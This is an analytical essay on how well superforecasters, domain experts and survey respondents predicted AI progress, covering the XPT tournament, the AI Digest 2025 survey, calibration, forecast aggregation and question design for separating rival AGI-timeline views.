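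Hatch doesn't accept Metaculus's Pros as a substitute for superforecasters and wants a new contest with the same questions, timing and information for both sides. If the true gap is 1.25 points and scores vary as much as they did in the spring, the contest would need about 840 independent questions to reduce the standard error to about 0.6, roughly half the gap.

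## What comparisons of AI forecasters have found

Two fairly large studies allow a comparison of AI forecasters. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters and subject experts answered the same questions about AI and other threats to humanity, and they badly underestimated AI progress. The AI Digest survey for 2025 drew people who already followed AI closely, and the median forecaster was about right on most benchmarks.

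### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

Before the tournament, there was little evidence on whether experts or skilled generalists forecast better. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the research, found surprisingly few studies, and in the best of them forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. The review also corrects a popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. The comparison behind that figure used the best method for combining many forecasters' answers, so it didn't measure how well a single superforecaster forecasts.

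The XPT ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants and 172 questions. Its organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, because they also wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four results in AI:

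| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

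The experts did better on all four questions. They led by 1.1 to 1.9 bits per question on the logarithmic score, or 6 bits in total. If the results had been independent, the experts would have given the whole set about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so it is safer to count them as little more than one result, to which the experts gave about 2.8 times as much probability.

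Neither group did well in absolute terms, and earlier forecasters had also underestimated progress. Starting in 2021, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI scores on MATH and MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt recalls that the first year's scores landed at the far upper end of what forecasters had predicted, and that experts Steinhardt talked to had also expected less progress. Steinhardt reviewed those forecasts in mid-2022, at about the time the XPT was running, so XPT participants could have learned from them.

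Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Plants captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The two fields have different experts, but specialists may generally expect a lot from the technology they work on. If so, part of the experts' lead on AI came from enthusiasm that happened to match a period of fast progress, and they would lose that part of the lead in a period when AI progressed more slowly than expected.

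Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

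### The 2025 survey

AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and the social network X. Most of the 421 respondents were early in their careers. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Respondents also estimated when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people. Half gave 2030 or earlier, and 90% gave 2040 or earlier. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that the result would be extremely bad for humanity.

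The numerical questions came out as follows. The last column shows how often respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
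| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

Some of the starting values and outcomes are disputable, but the errors clearly went in both directions. Epoch AI read a few dozen people's explanations of their forecasts. On Cybench, some had ignored the existing trend because the tasks looked hard. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test because these would invite scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, people expected companies to work hard on a benchmark they liked to advertise. They were probably right, but Epoch AI couldn't find a convincing reason why scores stopped near 81%. The models it had tested had solved 87% of the problems between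 them, so 88% wasn't an absurd forecast.

Other records of AI forecasts don't show a consistent bias either. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of public predictions about 2025, found that most had expected too much of AI, but it warns that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to be those who expect something impressive. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) found no overall bias in either direction in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, and no strong evidence that forecasts two years ahead were worse than forecasts less than a year ahead. The XPT's participants may have underestimated AI because of who they were, or because they answered just before ChatGPT came out. A grader correcting next year's forecasts for bias therefore can't assume that they will err in the same direction as an earlier group's.

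### What the intervals show about calibration

About 77% of the 906 intervals in the table contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. For revenue, 57.7% did, which looks like overconfidence, and for SWE-bench 87% did, which looks like too much caution.

However, coverage across people on one question is a poor test of calibration. Suppose 100 people all give the same perfectly calibrated interval. Coverage on that question will be 100% if the outcome falls inside the interval and 0% if it doesn't. Real respondents disagreed, so their coverage fell between these extremes, but each row of the table still depends on a single outcome. The average over seven questions is better evidence, although fast progress affects several of them at once.

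The people who gave intervals may also have been unusually careful, since intervals were optional and only 35% to 39% of the people who answered each question gave a valid one. The coverage figure for OSWorld was probably calculated using the original outcome of 66.3%, which Epoch AI's detailed analysis still used after the correction.

Coverage can't rank individual forecasters, because anyone can raise theirs by giving wider intervals. A forecast of 0% to 100% on SWE-bench Verified was certain to be right but uninformative. A grader who has only intervals can apply the quantile score to both ends, which penalises both misses and unnecessary width.

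### The leaderboard

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* said that good forecasters might appear on a leaderboard but gave no scoring rule. Epoch AI reports that scores ran from about −6 to 2, while large groups of respondents averaged close to zero on the benchmark questions. That pattern would fit a score that compares respondents with one another and penalizes a confident miss far more than it rewards a good forecast. With such a score, how skipped questions are treated matters a lot. Every question was optional, and 380 people answered the one on RE-Bench but only 317 the one on revenue.

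Ajeya Cotra came 3rd of 413, and Peter Wildeford, a forecaster with a strong record elsewhere, came 14th. The AI Futures Project lists Vollmer in 10th place, Thomas Larsen in 16th and Kokotajlo in 41st. These three were the only project staff who agreed to be named, and all finished in the top tenth. People had to choose whether to show their names before anyone knew the results, so the staff couldn't hide a bad rank afterwards. But the three are colleagues and probably think alike, so this is weaker evidence than three independent successes.

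General enthusiasm for AI can't explain their results. They gained most on Cybench, where progress beat the median forecast, and on public concern, which grew less than the median forecast. Vollmer lost most on SWE-bench Verified, and Kokotajlo and Larsen lost most on RE-Bench, in each case by predicting too much progress.

Cotra ranked third despite large errors, because lower-ranked respondents made larger ones. Planned Obsolescence records that Cotra's forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and far too low on revenue. Cotra entered them on 13 December 2024, about a week before o3 was announced.

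### Forecasters against simple rules

In the XPT, individual forecasters didn't beat two mechanical rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". This is partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no nuclear attack gets an excellent score in most years, even though it uses no information about nuclear weapons.

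This result covers all 38 questions together, so it isn't specific to AI. "No change" can hardly have done well on the four AI results above, since all four were large changes. The survey for 2025 allows a more direct comparison. Its median forecast was closer than "no change" on six of the seven numerical questions. On OSWorld, for example, the median forecast missed by about 13 percentage points and "no change" by 48. The exception was public concern, where "no change" missed by less than 0.2 points and the median forecast by almost 1.4.

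It is harder to beat a trend. The figures that Binksmith and colleagues showed respondents included OpenAI's annualised revenue of $1.6 billion in December 2023 and $3.6 billion in August 2024. That is growth of 2.25 times in eight months. Sixteen months remained until the end of 2025, so the same growth would give

$$3.6 \times 2.25^2 \approx 18.2 \text{ billion dollars}$$

Anthropic's revenue was expected to grow from $0.1 billion in September 2023 to $1 billion at the end of 2024. At that rate, it would reach $6.3 billion at the end of 2025. The two companies' combined revenue would then be $24.5 billion, not counting xAI.

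Simple arithmetic could therefore have brought a respondent within a third of a doubling of the actual $30.4 billion, while the median forecast missed by more than nine-tenths of a doubling. The calculation works even with the outdated figure for OpenAI, because it allows for the months since August. Many respondents instead wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year.

A good trend is easy to choose in hindsight. OpenAI's revenue grew only from $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion between June and August 2024, and extrapolating from those two months would have given a forecast of about $5.7 billion for the end of 2025. To make the baseline fair, the grader should set the rule for choosing the period at the same time as the question.

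### Why combining forecasts helps

The largest difference in the XPT's results was between individual forecasts and their median. The median was more accurate by about one standard deviation, which is several times the gap between the best and worst groups and enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that the median forecasts beat a forecast of no change, but no evidence that they beat a forecast that the trend would continue.

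The reason is easiest to see for averages and squared errors. If *n* people forecast *x<sub>i</sub>*, their average is *m* and the outcome is *y*, then

$$(m-y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-m)^2$$

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts, minus a term that measures how much they disagree. The average forecast can therefore never be worse than the typical individual forecast on this measure, and its advantage grows as the forecasters disagree more.

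Suppose three people forecast benchmark scores of 40%, 60% and 80%, and the outcome is 72%. Their squared errors are 1,024, 144 and 64, which average about 411. The disagreement term, which is the variance of the three forecasts, is about 267. Subtracting it from 411 gives 144, the squared error of the average forecast of 60%. The person who said 80% was still more accurate than the average, but combining forecasts is useful mostly because nobody knows in advance who will be closest.

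The equation doesn't hold exactly for medians, but they usually benefit for the same reason, and a single extreme answer hardly affects them. Extreme answers matter in this survey because some people predicted RE-Bench scores above the estimated maximum.

Averaging forecasts can't remove an error they all share. If all the forecasts are identical, the second term in the equation is zero, so the average is exactly as wrong as each forecast. The questionnaire gave everyone the same outdated revenue figure, so adding respondents wouldn't have corrected that error. Averaging the XPT's two groups would have given the four AI results a probability of only 17%, which is worse than the experts' figure. A grader who already has reason to think one group knows more about a subject should give that group more weight.

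A combined forecast can also be right for a poor reason. The survey's median for FrontierMath came so close only because low answers from before o3's sudden announcement offset high ones from after it. A repeat of the survey without such an announcement might be less accurate.

### Short-run accuracy and views of the long run

Questions about the year 2100 won't have answers for decades, so the XPT's organisers hoped to use accuracy on resolved questions to judge whose views on long-run risk deserve most trust. They compared each participant's accuracy on those questions with the same participant's estimates of several risks to humanity. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

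The test could have missed a modest relationship. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, so a true correlation of 0.1 would be hard to detect. The accuracy score also combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. If people who worry about AI did better on AI benchmarks and worse on climate technology, the two effects would partly cancel in the score.

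*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that domain experts in the XPT were more pessimistic than superforecasters about long-run threats, especially from AI. The domain experts also gave more probability to the AI progress that followed. But this is one comparison, and the two groups differ in many other ways.

Some people give the superforecasters' long-run views little weight. In the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one participant argues that their forecasts date from before ChatGPT, that their predictions about computing power were very wrong, and that they don't seem to know much about AI. The participant adds that the superforecasters were selected for skill at near-term political questions, which may not carry over to a new technology decades ahead. The objection about ChatGPT applies equally to the experts who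 answered in 2022. It is fair to doubt that the superforecasters' skill carries over, but nobody has shown that the experts' skill does either.

Even a clear lead on AI progress wouldn't show who is right about catastrophe. A forecast of catastrophe combines two judgements:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{powerful AI}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{powerful AI})$$

In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the risk at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Suppose the sceptics had thought powerful AI only 10% likely this century, and rapid progress then convinced them it was certain. If nothing else changed, their estimate would rise tenfold to 1.2%, still far below 20%. Most of the disagreement must therefore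 be about what powerful AI would do, and benchmark scores provide little evidence on that.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts about the prospect of conscious AI and had them predict their colleagues' answers. Here, also, accuracy was mostly unrelated to what people believed about the subject. Only four of about 50 correlations were significant at the 5% level. If there were no real relationships and the tests were independent, at least four would be significant by chance about a quarter of the time. The study also notes that a good score might just mean that someone had guessed who else was in the sample.

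In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 had an average score of −0.014 on the five benchmarks, and those who expected it later had an average of 0.059. The later group did slightly better, but a difference at least this large would appear 39% of the time if the two groups were equally good (p = 0.39).

In the survey, 90% of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, so most of the "later" group gave dates between 2031 and 2040. The comparison is therefore mainly between people who expected it soon and people who expected it slightly later, and it can't show how well someone who expects it in 2070 would have done.

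The AI Futures Project notes that the respondents' median date was 2030 and that their benchmark forecasts were about right, which "naively" puts the world on track for 2030. The qualifier matters because people with later dates were just as accurate on the benchmarks, so the same argument would put the world on track for their dates too.

### How rival views predict the same scores

Two people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. When Lifland described their disagreement, his median date for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil had publicly argued that AGI was several decades away. They differed crucially on how strongly benchmark progress is evidence of progress towards AGI.

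For example, two invented forecasters, Vera and Hugo, both think the longest time horizon is now 1 hour and will double every six months, so both forecast 4 hours for a year from now. Vera thinks AI can replace human researchers once its horizon reaches 160 hours, about a working month. That takes 7.3 doublings, or 3.7 years. Hugo thinks it needs 20,000 hours, about a working decade, which takes 14.3 doublings, or 7.1 years. He also expects companies to need another fifteen years to collect the right data and rebuild their work around AI, so he expects the change in about 22 years.

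If the horizon reaches exactly 4 hours next year, both forecasters get a perfect score, and the result is no evidence about which of them is right. Adding ten more benchmarks on which they agree wouldn't help. In practice the two camps differ somewhat. People in the survey who predicted earlier dates gave higher forecasts for FrontierMath. But small differences in probability provide only a little evidence, even when the difference in dates is large.

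An outcome is evidence for one view over another to the extent that the first gave it more probability. Here are two questions that someone might ask Vera and Hugo:

| Question | Vera | Hugo | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a given benchmark pass 90% this year? | 40% | 35% | 1.14 to 1 for Vera | 1.08 to 1 for Hugo |
| Will a leading AI company halve its research staff within three years without its models improving more slowly? | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 for Vera | 2 to 1 for Hugo |

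If Vera's probabilities are right, the second question will on average favour her by 0.55 bits:

$$0.6 \log_2 \frac{0.6}{0.2} + 0.4 \log_2 \frac{0.4}{0.8} \approx 0.55$$

The same calculation for the benchmark gives 0.008 bits. It would take about 70 independent benchmark questions to match the one about staff.

### Questions that would separate them

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, because nobody can be calibrated on AGI itself. It describes extending track records to long-range questions as an open problem. Such tournaments would show who is good at forecasting the next two years. They would also help with the long run only if the organisers chose milestones on which people with rival long-run views disagree.

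In 2025, revenue didn't separate the two views very well, even though it depends on whether AI is useful rather than on whether it passes tests. Epoch AI considers a popular summary of the debate, that models become impressive at the rate people with early dates predict but useful at the rate people with late dates predict. The revenue figures don't fit this summary, since companies earned more than respondents to a survey expected, even though many of them had early dates. Someone like Hugo can also accept that AI products sell quickly while doubting that they will soon replace researchers.

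METR's finding of an acceleration at Anthropic bears more directly on the real disagreement, especially METR's guess that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. But METR measured only a rise in a capabilities index, and Hugo doubts that such an index captures what researchers do.

Planned Obsolescence has a more direct test. AI research would count as almost fully automated if the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and progress on the relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance of reaching that point by the end of the year. Nobody is likely to run the experiment, so the outcome would probably depend on a panel's judgement or on evidence from partial cuts.

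Extreme milestones may also provide almost no evidence for years. If a sceptic had given this one 0.1%, a "yes" would favour Cotra by 100 to 1, but a "no" would favour the sceptic by only 1.11 to 1. Questions are most useful when both sides give moderate probabilities that are far apart, such as 60% and 20%.

The 22 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's project looked for such questions together. They wanted ones that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would, on average, change their beliefs about the risk from AI the most. This approach is limited because consistent forecasters can't expect their probabilities to rise on average. A consistent forecaster who puts the risk at 0.12% can see at most a 1.2% chance of ever raising that to 10%, so they must expect to remain sceptical whatever questions the group finds. That may partly explain Karger and colleagues' finding that neither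 side in the XPT moved the other much in four months of discussion.

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Other questions cover the share of adults in rich countries who are in the workforce and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. These are closer to what Vera and Hugo disagree about, but even Vera might expect little change in either figure until AI has been doing researchers' work for several years.
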